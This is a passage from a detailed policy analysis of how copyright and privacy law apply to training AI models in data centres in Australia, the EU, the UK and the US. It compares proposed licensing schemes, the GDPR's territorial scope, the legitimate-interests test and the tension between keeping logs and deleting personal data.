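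New duties could unintentionally increase operators' liability for authorising infringement. If the AI standards required operators to check their tenants' data, or gave them a contractual right to stop a training run over copyright, operators would have more power to prevent infringement and would find it harder to justify not using it. Parliament could avoid this by stating that complying with the standards does not count as authorising infringement.

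Australia's safe harbours would give little help to most companies in the position of the Western Downs landlord. They limit the remedies against a service provider that meets certain conditions, such as having a policy for cutting off repeat infringers. They cover carriage service providers, which are essentially telecommunications companies, and since 2018 also libraries, schools and similar institutions, but generally not ordinary cloud companies. A telecommunications company that stored a customer's dataset might therefore be protected where a specialist AI cloud offering the same service was not.

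*Cox v Sony* greatly reduced American providers' risk of liability for their customers' copyright infringement. Record companies had won a US$1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider, for its customers' file sharing. On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously held that Cox was not liable. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* explains that a provider is now liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can show this intent by proving that the provider encouraged the infringement or sold a service tailored to it.

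Knowing about a customer's infringement is no longer enough to make a company liable for it. Ochoa writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seemingly rejected an older standard, under which a company could be liable if it knew about infringement and materially contributed to it. A cloud company that rents out general-purpose chips should not be liable under the new test, even if it suspects what one customer is doing. It might still face a claim of vicarious liability if it could control the infringement and profited directly from it, but a provider that charges the same hourly price whatever data its customers use has a good argument that it does not profit directly.

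The American safe harbours remain available as a second defence. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the court treated them only as defences, so failing to qualify doesn't in itself make a provider liable. In *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, Perkins Coie expects most providers to keep meeting their conditions to get the extra protection.

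EU and British law protect companies that host customers' files unless they know about illegal material and fail to act quickly. This protection is broader than Australia's because it covers ordinary cloud storage. Unlike the American test, it makes a notice from a rights holder important. A landlord that only rents out space doesn't store files, so it would have to argue that it neither copied anything nor took part in the copying.

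### One dataset in four cities

Suppose a company gathers a dataset in Virginia and copies it to data centres in Sydney, Frankfurt and London, then trains a commercial language model in each of the four places. The dataset contains a newspaper archive licensed for AI training worldwide, ordinary web pages, web pages whose owners have opted out in a robots.txt file, and books from a pirate site. Nobody has given permission for anything except the archive, and all the works are still in copyright.

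| Part of the dataset | Sydney | Frankfurt | London | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed newspaper archive | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Web pages without an opt-out | Very probably infringes | Lawful on the Advocate General's view | Very probably infringes | Unsettled, with two early rulings for developers |
| Web pages with an opt-out | Very probably infringes | Infringes | Very probably infringes | Unsettled, and the opt-out is not decisive |
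| Pirated books | Infringes | Infringes | Infringes | Keeping a permanent library infringes, on one judge's ruling |

In Frankfurt, the company could probably make its training lawful by deleting the opted-out pages and the pirated books. In Sydney or London, it would also have to delete or get licences for the ordinary web pages, which may be most of the dataset. In Virginia, it could keep the web pages and defend itself in court if sued, but it should delete the pirated books and buy copies.

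Deleting material in one place would not excuse copying in another. If the company kept the pirated books in Virginia and trained in Frankfurt without them, the books' authors could still sue in the United States over the copies in Virginia. And if the model trained in Virginia had memorised a German song, putting that model on a server in Frankfurt could infringe copyright in Germany.

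## Could payment or permission for training data be made a condition of training in a country?

Under current Australian law, a developer that trained a frontier model at Western Downs would very probably infringe the copyright in most of its dataset. Parliament could remove that risk, but the government wants creators to benefit in exchange. Under the deal now being discussed, developers would get legal certainty if they trained in Australia, and writers, musicians and artists would get payment, control over their work, or both.

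According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, Treasury briefing notes recorded Anthropic's position that investment in model development was "contingent on clarity of copyright settings". *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026) reported that Anthropic was pushing to be able to train legally in Australia before its stock exchange listing. In September, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, said her company "isn't ready" to discuss local training until it gets past the copyright barriers, according to *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (Information Age, 2026).

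Dean Ormston, chief executive of the music royalty body APRA AMCOS, replied that investment conditional on a country rewriting its intellectual property law "is not investment". But he wants developers to train in Australia under licence, and he invited them to say what they need and negotiate a price. Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI* reports that the industry minister, Tim Ayres, called the situation "a stalemate if there's not leadership from government".

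If the AI standards made developers pay into an arts fund but the Copyright Act stayed the same, authors could still sue a developer that had paid in full. Parliament would also have to change copyright law for payment to give developers permission. The standards could then add a check, such as refusing approval for a training run until the developer shows that it has the necessary licences.

### The promise and the drafts

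In July, Albanese promised artists control, including over "the price and value of their work", and called anything less theft. He did not say which licensing model would deliver this. The creative-sector condition in PM&C's September consultation paper is much vaguer. Its heading is only about helping people in the creative and media sectors "to thrive", with no mention of permission or price.

Three days before that consultation opened, Senator David Pocock tabled screenshots of a confidential government document called "AI on Australian Terms", which contained two proposals. Under one, a developer could train on any unprotected Australian material once it had made financial deals with enough rights companies. Under the other, developers would sign deals with collecting societies, which would also license the work of non-members in the same industry. Under both, creators who wanted to keep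 their work out of AI training would have to "digitally protect" it.

The proposal to require a set number of deals would probably push prices down. Suppose the law required ten deals and thirty large rights companies were willing to negotiate. Each company would know that the developer could go to one of the others and, after the tenth deal, could use everyone else's unprotected work without paying. Companies would therefore compete to sign early, and a self-published novelist would have no deal to offer.

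The shadow attorney-general, Michaelia Cash, called the plan a text and data mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on". The government had already ruled out such an exception. The Greens also attacked the plan. Labor lacks a Senate majority, so it normally needs the Coalition or the Greens to pass a law. The government says it is still consulting and wants creators to have both control and compensation.

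The formal discussion began in October 2025, when the Attorney-General's Department asked its Copyright and AI Reference Group to examine a paid collective licensing framework. The department's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Reference Group (CAIRG)* lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as participants, but not Anthropic, the developer pressing hardest to train in Australia. Thomsons' *The copyright dilemma of AI* (2025) summarises the three options in the department's consultation paper: keep voluntary licensing, create a statutory licence (which grants permission by law in return for payment), or allow extended collective licences (which cover non-members of a collecting society unless they opt out). A policy group has since proposed a fourth option, a government training permit with a separate fund for creators.

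| Model | Who gives permission | Who sets the price | Can a creator refuse? | How small rights holders are paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary licensing | The rights holder, or a society it has authorised | The parties to the deal | Yes | If they get a deal or join a society that has one |
| Statutory licence | Parliament | The parties, or the Copyright Tribunal if they disagree | No | Through a collecting society |
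| Extended collective licence | A collecting society | The society and the developer | Yes, by opting out | Through the society, whether or not they are members |
| Training permit and fund | The government | The government | Australians can opt out | Through the fund, under rules the government writes |

### Voluntary licensing

The Copyright Agency, which collects money for writers, publishers and visual artists, thinks the present system works. In its *Response to CAIRG Copyright and AI Consultation Paper* (2025), it told the government that it knew of no unmet licensing needs for AI development in Australia. It already offers companies a licence that lets their staff use news articles in prompts to AI tools. It wanted a chance to solve any real, rather than hypothetical, problems developers had getting licences.

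According to the Treasury notes, Anthropic has since said that a "long tail" of small rights holders makes it hard to identify the owners of works and buy the rights. APRA AMCOS called this a "convenient smokescreen". AI companies have offered to pay into a fund for musicians and artists in return for a copyright exemption, which the Australian Writers' Guild called "corporate welfare".

Each side is right about a different kind of work. A developer that wants songs can negotiate with APRA AMCOS for many of them at once. No equivalent body represents the people who write blogs, product reviews and forum posts. Suppose a frontier developer had to contact five million website owners at a cost of A$20 each. It could afford the A$100 million total, but if a fifth of the owners never replied, it would have to leave out a million websites or risk being sued over them. The number of owners who can't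 be reached is therefore a stronger argument for changing the law than the cost of trying to contact them.

Small rights holders can struggle to arrange licences. Screenrights, which collects royalties for film and television, surveyed its members for its *Submission responding to the Copyright and AI Consultation Paper* (2025). It found that 64.2% of respondents were willing to license their work to AI developers or at least not opposed. Of these, 82.3% could not arrange a licence themselves or were unsure whether they could. So about 53% of all respondents were open to licensing but not confident they could arrange it. The survey covers members of only one society in one industry, but it weakens the argument that voluntary licensing already serves everyone who wants to license their work.

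The Copyright Agency says a developer that doesn't disclose its training data, and thinks it is unlikely to be caught, has little reason to buy a licence. The Agency mentions a French idea for changing this, under which courts would presume that an AI company had used cultural works unless the company proved otherwise.

To check compliance, a regulator would need a list of the datasets used in a training run and the licence for each. Storage records at the data centre could help, because they show which files were copied onto the system and when. Those records belong to the developer or the compute provider, not the data centre's landlord.

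### A statutory licence

Australia already has several statutory licences. The best known lets schools copy text and images for teaching in return for fair payment. A school's representatives promise the collecting society in writing that they will pay, and teachers can start copying before the two sides agree on a price. If negotiations fail, the Copyright Tribunal sets the price. Under the same rules, an AI developer could start training as soon as it had promised in writing to pay.

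Developers would get wide access to data and face very little legal risk. According to Thomsons' summary, the government's paper acknowledges that the fee might put them at a disadvantage against rivals who train for free in other countries, but adds that legal certainty might make up for this.

The schools licence also gives creators reasons to worry. It protects teachers who copy from pirate sites, so a similar licence for AI would need to expressly exclude pirated books. The Copyright Agency has also agreed with schools to leave some kinds of website material out of the price negotiations, although teachers may still copy it. If the Tribunal treated AI training the same way, developers could lawfully train on a large part of the web and pay its authors nothing. Prices can also become outdated. The Agency says the old caps on fees in the statutory licence for broadcasting sound recordings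 no longer reflect current circumstances.

Screenrights runs statutory licences and supports them, but it opposes one for AI. It says that Parliament should only take away the right to refuse where the public interest is unequivocal, and that commercial AI development does not meet this test. In its survey, 35.8% of respondents said they would not license their work to AI developers at all. Screenrights also worries about Indigenous cultural material, whose custodians may have rules about who can see or use it, because a royalty does not repair the harm done when those rules are broken.

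Governments can already use copyright material for their own AI projects under a separate statutory licence, as long as they pay fairly. Screenrights gives the example of an education department building an AI tutor. This licence covers only government purposes, so it would not help Anthropic train a commercial model.

A regulator would only have to check that the developer had sent its notice, paid, and accurately reported how much of each kind of work it had used. It would not have to check permissions. The accuracy of the report is hard to check, because a regulator could use chip-hours at the data centre to detect an undeclared training run, but not to tell whether the developer trained on ten thousand novels or ten million.

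### An extended collective licence

Screenrights prefers an extended collective licence, which lets a society that represents many owners license non-members' works too. Suppose a developer wants to train a video model on 100,000 Australian television programmes. Screenrights describes a process in which the society would first get the informed consent of a substantial share of its affected members. It would then apply to a government body, probably the competition regulator, for authority to include non-members' programmes. It would advertise the plan so that owners could opt out, and negotiate the price and terms with the developer. Once the licence was agreed, owners who hadn't opted out couldn't sue the developer for the training it covered, and the society would have to treat members and non-members equally when it paid them.

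Unlike with a statutory licence, the developer could not start training until the parties had agreed on every term. This would give the society bargaining power, including over non-financial terms such as limits on what the finished model may produce.

The Copyright Agency thinks an extended licence would add little for text and images, because its voluntary licences already cover so much that the extra works would not justify the administrative cost. Screenrights disagrees, partly because it handles different works. The rights in a film are complicated, and Screenrights says voluntary collective licences in its sector often fail because owners don't respond, rather than because they object. Parliament could therefore allow extended licences in general but authorise them only for industries that need them.

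How the opt-out works determines how fair the system is to people who have never heard of it. In Sweden and Norway, some licences automatically exclude a work if the society has a special reason to think its owner objects. If an author had publicly said she would never license her books to AI companies, they would be excluded without her filling in a form. The government's leaked version would require much more of creators, who would have to protect their work digitally. Screenrights opposes requiring rights holders to opt out digitally, arguing that AI companies routinely ignore such measures.

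Objections made after training are another difficulty, because a developer can delete a film from its dataset but cannot easily remove the film's influence from a model it has already trained. Screenrights would leave this to the terms of each licence. A fixed cut-off date before each training run would be easier to enforce. The developer would have to exclude everything on the opt-out list on that date, and later objections would apply to the next run. An inspector could compare a saved copy of the list with the developer's record of its training data.

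If the owners of too many popular works opt out, developers may not think the licence is worth buying. Screenrights expects many large rights holders to opt out so that they can sell directly. It accepts that some licences might fail as a result, and says this would be the right outcome if most owners did not want to sell.

### A training permit with a separate fund

The chief executive of Good Ancestors, which proposed the permit, argues in *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* (The Strategist, 2026) that licensing alone cannot support frontier training. The chief executive's reason is that a developer could sign every licence available in Australia and still be sued by copyright owners it could not reach, many of them overseas.

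Under the proposal, the government would sell permits for AI training in Australia. A permit holder would pay a fee into general government revenue, respect opt-outs by Australian rights holders, and meet the data-centre expectations and other national-interest conditions. In return, copyright would not restrict the holder's training, and the government would help it get electricity for new sites sooner. Separately, the government would pay creators from a fund modelled on the Public Lending Right, which compensates Australian authors and publishers for sales lost to library borrowing.

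Because the fee and the fund are separate, nobody has to work out what each book contributed to a model before paying its author. A permit would not let developers bypass paywalls or other technical protections, so publishers could still sell access to protected archives. The Strategist cites existing deals of this kind with HarperCollins and the Associated Press.

Because no law would connect the fee to the fund, a future government could also cut the fund and keep collecting the fee. Creators would have no say over the fee and could not negotiate their share. For an author who has not opted out, the permit works much like the text and data mining exception that the government rejected, except that developers pay the Treasury for using it.

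The permit is the easiest of the four models to attach to a facility. It could specify the site and the maximum size of the training run, and a compute provider could refuse to start a large run without one. A regulator could check the size against chip-hours, but would still need the developer's data records to check opt-outs. Parliament would also have to decide what happens if a permit holder breaks a condition unrelated to copyright. If a developer could lose its copyright protection halfway through a run for using too much water, the permit it had paid for would provide much less certainty.

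The proposal's biggest legal problem is its treatment of foreign rights holders. Most of the data for a frontier model comes from outside Australia, so a permit has to cover foreign works to be useful. But the proposed opt-out is for Australians, and the fund resembles a scheme for Australian authors. An American novelist could therefore lose the right to object to copying in Queensland and receive no payment.

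About 60 organisations, most of them foreign, wrote to Albanese on 19 October to oppose a funding pool, a set number of deals and extended collective licensing. News/Media Alliance (2026) and the other signatories say the reported plans would clearly violate several treaties, including the Berne Convention and Australia's free trade agreement with the United States. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) adds that a fund only for Australians would break the trade agreement's rule on treating Americans equally.

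Lobby groups are making these arguments about plans that the government has not turned into a bill, so "clearly" is too strong. Treaties allow exceptions that don't unreasonably harm rights holders, and fair payment can make the harm more reasonable. This defence is much stronger for a licence that pays foreign and Australian authors alike than for a permit that leaves foreign authors unpaid.

The Coalition also warns that companies could not export models trained under such a scheme to markets such as the EU and the United States. That depends on whether courts there would treat the model itself as an infringing copy. London's High Court declined to do so in the Getty case.

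### Sharing A$100 million

The amount each person receives from a fund depends heavily on how many people it has to pay. Suppose developers pay A$100 million a year into a fund, and the government divides it equally among the recipients.

| | 50,000 creators | 500,000 creators |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share | A$2,000 | A$200 |
| After A$30 per person in administration | A$1,970 | A$170 |
| Share of total spent on administration | 1.5% | 15% |

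Writers earn an average of A$18,000 a year from their work, according to Jennifer Mills, chair of the Australian Society of Authors (The Queenslander, *Caution on copyright changes as Claude comes to town*, 2026). A payment of A$2,000 would raise that by 11%, and A$200 by about 1%. For comparison, Screenrights made A$43.5 million available to its more than 5,200 members in 2024–25, an average of at most about A$8,400 each.

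Equal shares are also unlikely, because successful authors will argue that their books matter more. If the top 1% of 50,000 creators received half the money, those 500 would get A$100,000 each and the rest about A$1,010 each. If treaties required Australia to include 20 million foreign creators, an equal share would be A$5, far less than the assumed cost of paying it.

The same A$100 million is small for a large developer. It is about US$71 million at the exchange rate implied by press reports of Anthropic's plans. That would pay for roughly three weeks of chips at the 100 MW site in the earlier example, or a day and a half at Western Downs if chips filled it at the same hourly price. Giving 500,000 creators A$2,000 a year each would take A$1 billion a year, or about two weeks of chips at Western Downs. The size of a A$100 million fund would therefore depend more on what the government was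 willing to ask for than on what a frontier developer could afford.

### Proposals in India and Europe

India considered a statutory licence for AI training in 2026. According to the Digital Creators Coalition, which opposes such licences, the proposal has not moved forward since the US government, creators and technology companies all objected. Nasscom, India's technology industry body, argued that the government should first find out whether voluntary deals were already working. Some technology companies evidently did not think guaranteed access was worth a compulsory fee. Australia's Productivity Commission similarly recommends waiting three years before creating any AI exemption.

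The European Parliament has also been exploring compulsory licences, although the Commission would have to propose one because Parliament cannot introduce EU legislation itself. A compulsory licence would have a different effect in the EU than in Australia. EU law probably already lets developers train on works whose owners have not opted out, so for those works the licence would add a payment. Owners who had opted out would lose their right to refuse. In Australia, where developers need permission for almost everything, every owner would lose that right. India's proposal was closer to the Australian option, because it too would have let developers train without the owner's authorisation.

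Britain seems to be relying on voluntary deals for now. In an October letter, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), the chair of the culture committee asked ministers what they were doing to support the "emerging collective licensing market", especially for small and independent creators.

### Can artists keep control under a statutory licence?

Albanese promised artists control over both the use of their work and its price. If he meant this literally, a statutory licence would break the promise, because a songwriter could not stop a developer from using her songs, and the Copyright Tribunal could impose a price she thought was too low.

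A society that negotiates for songwriters has little bargaining power if it can't refuse permission. The developer can keep training while the talks continue, and it knows that at worst it will have to pay what the Tribunal considers fair. This would weaken any government argument that songwriters would control the price together through the society.

An opt-out would give creators who know about it control over the use of their work. It would give them less control over price, since those who stayed in would have to accept what the society or the government had negotiated. That is easier to justify for a member who voted for the deal than for a non-member who missed the advertisement and never agreed to anything.

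Voluntary licensing fits the promise best, and most Australians seem to support its basic principle of requiring permission. In a poll of 1,524 adults released by the recording industry's association, 78% wanted to keep the rule that AI companies need permission, and 9% wanted to change it (Laguilles (2026), in *Australians oppose copyright changes for AI training*). The association has an interest in the result, but the gap is very large. The poll is better evidence that Australians support requiring permission than that they oppose any particular payment scheme.

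The parliamentary committee was less clear about permission. According to Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators' work*, it recommended making payment to creators "easier and fairer" but did not say how this would work. Four days before the committee reported, Shine Lawyers began investigating a possible class action against developers including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Bansal notes that a payment scheme would let developers train on creators' work if they paid, whereas a class action would rest on the claim that they needed consent.

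Copyright owners also need to know who has used their work before they can refuse, negotiate or sue. The committee recommended transparency about training data, and Screenrights calls it essential whichever licensing model Australia chooses. A disclosure duty could take effect before Parliament decides on licensing. For each large training run in Australia, the developer would give the regulator a list of its data sources and keep a more detailed record for inspection. A musician could then find out whether a company had used her songs.

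The government could come close to Albanese's promise by requiring developers to get voluntary licences from owners who can be found, and by allowing extended licences, with easy opt-outs, in industries that want such licences. This would not give Anthropic full certainty, because some owners would still be impossible to find. If the developer had searched properly, Parliament could limit those owners' claims to a reasonable fee and let them exclude their work from future training runs once they came forward. That would breach the promise for owners who could not be found, but all other owners could still refuse.

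## How does privacy law apply to training at a data centre?

A developer could license every work in its dataset and still break privacy law, because the people named in those works have separate rights over information about themselves. For example, a newspaper can license an article about a criminal trial, but it cannot give permission on behalf of the victim and witnesses named in it.

Personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, enters training sets in several ways. Crawlers copy names, opinions and photographs from news sites, forums and social media. Developers also obtain datasets compiled by other organisations and reuse data they already hold, such as customers' conversations with a chatbot. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), Australia's privacy regulator, says in its *Guidance on privacy and developing and training generative AI models*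 that developers must also check labels and metadata for personal data, such as patients' details attached to a set of brain scans.

Copyright can still affect whether the use of personal data is lawful. The OAIC says that collecting personal information in breach of legislation is unlawful, so a developer that infringed copyright by scraping pages in Sydney might have broken privacy law too. A new copyright licence would solve that problem, but the developer would still have to comply with the rest of privacy law.

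### Controllers and processors

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) divides responsibility between two roles. A controller decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and follows its instructions.

In a training run, the developer is the controller because it chooses the data and the purpose. A compute provider that stores the dataset and runs the job is normally a processor, even if its staff never look at the data. A landlord that supplies only the hall, power and cooling is probably neither for the training data, though it is the controller of its own security footage and visitor records. If a compute provider used a customer's dataset to train its own model, it would become a controller and need its own legal justification.

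Australia's Privacy Act does not distinguish between controllers and processors. Its duties apply to organisations that collect, use or hold personal information, and an organisation holds information if it possesses or controls a record containing it. A compute provider with a customer's dataset on its drives may therefore have its own duty to protect that data. In 2023 the Australian government agreed in principle to introduce the distinction. This would help the drafters of the AI standards, who have to divide duties among the same companies.

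### A US developer in a German data centre

The GDPR covers data processing connected with the activities of a company's establishment in the EU, wherever the computers are. It also covers companies with no establishment there if they use the data of people in the EU when offering them goods or services or monitoring their behaviour.

Suppose a Californian developer with no European office or customers rents chips from a German cloud company and trains a model on American web pages. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addressed this kind of arrangement in its guidelines on the GDPR's territorial scope. It considers each company separately. The German provider is established in the EU, so it must:

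- have a contract with the developer and follow its instructions
- keep records and secure the data
- tell the developer about any breach
- cooperate with the privacy regulator
- follow EU rules on sending personal data abroad.

These duties apply even if every person in the dataset is American. But hiring a processor in the EU does not by itself bring the developer under the GDPR. The EDPB gives the example of a Mexican retailer that serves only Mexicans and uses a Spanish company to process its customers' data. The Spanish company must meet the GDPR's duties for processors, but the retailer is not subject to the GDPR.

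The German provider would have to guard the dataset carefully, even though nobody would have a GDPR duty to justify collecting it. The EDPB says the EU must not become a "data haven" and that processors there must also obey other laws, such as those on public order. That obligation is a weak safeguard in a data centre, because the provider usually can't see what its customer is training on.

Few frontier developers would be in that position for long, since most want European customers. The table shows how the answer changes with the developer's business.

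| US developer's position | Does the GDPR bind the developer? | Who else has duties over the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Rents German chips; no EU office or customers | Not because of the rental | The provider, as processor |
| Rents German chips; has a sales office in Dublin | Probably, if the office's sales and the training are closely linked | The provider, as processor |
| Rents German chips; no EU office, but sells a chatbot to people in the EU | Very probably when it trains on those customers' chats; less clearly when it trains on scraped pages | The provider, as processor |
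| Leases a German hall and installs its own chips and staff | Probably, because the hall looks like an establishment | Probably nobody |

The sales office matters because the EDPB considers the GDPR to cover a foreign company's processing if it is "inextricably linked" to the work of an EU office, even if that office handles no data. Its example is a Chinese online shop with a marketing office in Berlin. A Dublin office that sells access to a model depends on the training that produced it, so the link seems strong. If regulators agreed, the GDPR would still apply if the developer moved the training to Virginia. Privacy law depends mostly on where the company operates, unlike copyright law, which depends mostly on where the servers are.

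### Legitimate interests

A controller under the GDPR needs a legal ground for using personal data. Developers cannot get consent from everyone mentioned on the web, so they usually rely on "legitimate interests", which requires weighing the company's reasons against the rights of the people concerned. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the European Data Protection Board issued at the Irish regulator's request, explains how the three-step test for this ground applies to AI.

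The developer's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Building a chatbot to assist users can qualify. The processing must also be necessary, which it is not if the developer could achieve its purpose with much less personal data or none. A frontier developer might justify keeping biographies of politicians but would struggle to explain why it needed private phone numbers.

The last step is to weigh the developer's interests against those of the people whose data it uses. Regulators consider how sensitive the data is, how much there is, and whether people could reasonably have expected this use. A minister who publishes a speech can expect strangers to analyse it, but a teenager who described an illness on a small forum ten years ago probably didn't expect a company to train on the post. Extra protections can help the developer's case, but the EDPB does not count measures that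 the GDPR already requires.

People can also object for reasons relating to their own situation, and the developer must then stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. As with copyright opt-outs, the most practical response is to remove the data before the next training run.

The GDPR prohibits the use of sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions, unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interests are not one. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole dataset under the prohibition. A dataset of fifteen trillion tokens is certain to contain at least one such item, so the ruling, read literally, makes most training on scraped web data unlawful in the EU, even if the developer passes the three-step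 test. One exception covers information that people have clearly chosen to make public themselves, but not what others post about them.

### Can a model be anonymous?

If a model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself. The EDPB would accept that a model is anonymous only if each person in the training set has an insignificant chance of having their personal data extracted, either by analysing the weights or by asking the model questions. This is hard to achieve with large datasets. If a dataset mentions 500 million people and each has a one-in-a-million chance of having their data extracted, the expected number of people affected is 500.

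Regulators would judge the claim from the developer's records, including those of its data sources, filtering and tests against known attacks. They might expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only employees can use. A developer that cannot support its claim may have broken the GDPR's duty to demonstrate compliance.

If a model isn't anonymous, its weights are themselves personal data, so storing a checkpoint at a data centre in Frankfurt would count as processing, and its theft would be a data breach. Unlawful training can also create problems for other businesses that later use the model, and the EDPB expects them to make appropriate checks that the developer did not train it unlawfully. If the developer has made the model anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect its later use.

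A small business that deploys an AI system may be unable to check much about how the developer handled privacy. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) argues that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that deploy their systems. Requiring developers to supply a record of their privacy checks would help those businesses and compute providers.

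### What the EU's amendments have changed

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The part on the AI Act took effect in July 2026 and postponed some of that law's deadlines. The part on the GDPR was still a proposal in early December 2026, so the rules on training with personal data had not changed.

Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* explains that the Commission's proposal would have narrowed the definition of personal data and confirmed that developers may rely on legitimate interests to train AI. In April, a draft from the Council of the EU, which represents member states, rejected the clause on training, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But on 21 October the Council agreed a negotiating position that includes a version of the clause, now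 called Article 88bis.

Under the changes described in KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), developers could rely on legitimate interests for both building and running AI, and people would keep the right to object. Sensitive data could remain in a training set only as an incidental residue. A developer that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, prevent it from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. These changes would remove much of the difficulty that the 2023 ruling created.

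The privacy campaigner Max Schrems calls the clause a "digital expropriation of Europeans" in *AI*, a statement from his organisation, noyb. He argues that AI companies' profits would typically override people's rights. noyb correctly says that the right to object adds little, because people already have it. But KIberblick points out that the balancing test would remain, because it is part of the legal ground the clause relies on. A developer could still fail that test on the facts of its case, unless regulators treated the clause as deciding the test in advance.

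White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council did not change the definition of personal data. It added a rule on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and other direct identifiers. Such data would not count as personal for a third party that cannot identify the people in it. Processors would remain subject to the GDPR in every case, so a compute provider could not use this rule to avoid its duties. The rule might not help a frontier developer much either, because a company that has copied much of the web is unusually well equipped to identify people.

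According to Stroebele Romero (2026), *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, the European Parliament's political groups were still far apart in October, and Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. A developer planning a training run in Frankfurt next year should assume that the existing rules will apply.

### Australia's Privacy Act

The Privacy Act generally covers organisations with an annual turnover above A$3 million. If a company is incorporated in Australia or carries on business there, the Act also covers what it does in other countries. The OAIC says companies that provide digital platform services to Australians will generally meet this test. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell to Australians, so the Act probably applies to their training in Virginia as well as any in Queensland.

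The location of the data centre matters more for a developer that trains in Australia but sells nothing there. The OAIC looks at whether the transactions that make up or support the business take place in the country. Leasing a hall, buying power and running thousands of chips would probably meet this test. But a new developer with almost no sales could fall below the turnover threshold, as it could under California's revenue test.

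Organisations may collect only the personal information they reasonably need, and must do so by lawful and fair means. The OAIC considers scraping a generally covert way to collect it. Whether scraping is also unfair depends on factors such as what people would expect, how sensitive the information is and whether they published it themselves. Collecting sensitive information normally requires consent, and a website's failure to block crawlers does not count as consent. A developer that has collected sensitive information without consent generally has to delete it.

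This rule covers many photographs, because a picture can reveal a person's race or health. Even if Parliament created a statutory licence for training on photographs, developers might still need consent from the people in them. The OAIC applies the same rules to datasets that developers buy, and recommends asking the seller for contractual assurances about where the data came from.

Another rule limits how a company can reuse information it already holds. A bank that recorded customers' questions in order to answer them can use the recordings for training if the customers consent. Otherwise, the bank normally has to show that the customers would reasonably expect this use and that the use is related to the original purpose. The OAIC thinks this will often be hard to show for AI training, and advises companies in doubt to seek consent and offer a real chance to opt out.

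The Act also requires an organisation that discloses personal information to an overseas recipient to take reasonable steps to make sure the recipient follows the Australian Privacy Principles. The organisation is generally responsible if the recipient doesn't. This rule can apply even when the data is stored in Australia. Suppose a Brisbane hospital gives patients' scans to an American developer training a model at Western Downs. If the developer's engineers in San Francisco can open the scans, the hospital has probably disclosed them overseas, though they may never leave Queensland.

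Privacy law is being reformed, though not specifically for AI training. Amendments passed in 2024 let people sue over serious invasions of privacy and let the government list countries whose privacy protection is good enough for personal information to be disclosed there. Telecompaper's *Australian government outlines AI consumer safety priorities* reports that the government has since promised "further privacy reforms" as part of a wider package on AI and consumer safety. The AI standards could therefore become law while the privacy rules they depend on are still changing.

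### Disclosing datasets without exposing people

A songwriter who wants to know whether a developer used her work needs a detailed list of the sources of its training data. The developer will want to hide that list from competitors, and publishing it in full could harm people outside the dispute, for example by pointing readers to a forum post about somebody's illness. The EU's public summary of training data avoids most of this harm but is too general to show whether her work was used.

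Australia could require developers to publish a summary of their training data and to give the regulator a full index that only it can search. A songwriter would prove she owns her songs, and the regulator would tell her whether they appear in the index. European regulators already have grounds to ask for something similar, since the European Data Protection Board says a developer's records should ideally include the web addresses of its sources.

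The index would take up only 660 gigabytes for five billion pages, with 100 bytes for each address and 32 for a digital fingerprint of the content. Handling requests would cost more than storing the index, at A$5 million a year if 100,000 creators each made a request that took A$50 of staff time. Simple fingerprints would also miss a copy of a song that differed by a single word, and creators would have to trust an answer they could not check. If a case went further, a court could let a creator's lawyers inspect the index under a confidentiality order.

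### Keeping logs that privacy law would delete

Safety investigators want developers to keep their records, but privacy law generally requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the Medicare portal incident, so a policy of deleting agent logs after 30 days could have destroyed the evidence. Copyright cases can cause the same conflict. In 2025, a US court hearing newspapers' claims ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had deleted.

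A fixed legal period for keeping logs would settle most of this in Australia, because the Privacy Act lets organisations keep information if another law requires it. Twelve months seems reasonable for agent logs. The government learned of the Medicare incident after 83 days, so a 90-day limit would have left investigators only a week before the logs were deleted. The developer should replace names with codes where it can, encrypt the logs and record everyone who opens them. It should delete the logs when the period ends unless the regulator has opened an investigation.

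Storing agents' logs is cheap. If a billion agent runs each left a one-megabyte log, storing them all for a year at US$20 per terabyte a month would cost US$240,000. The risk of theft is a bigger concern than the expense, because the logs could contain any personal data the agents had come across.

Training data needs a different rule. If a developer finds medical records in its dataset, keeping them for a year in case an investigator asks for them would defeat the purpose of deleting them. The developer could instead log where the records came from, when it removed them and which training runs had used them. Investigators would then be unable to examine the records themselves, which might matter if they suspected tampering.

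An Australian retention law would not fully protect a developer that is also subject to the GDPR. Under the GDPR, a legal obligation justifies keeping personal data only if it comes from EU or member state law. The developer would need another ground, probably legitimate interests, so the Australian rule should not require developers to keep more personal data than investigators are likely to need.

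### Inspecting a site with other customers

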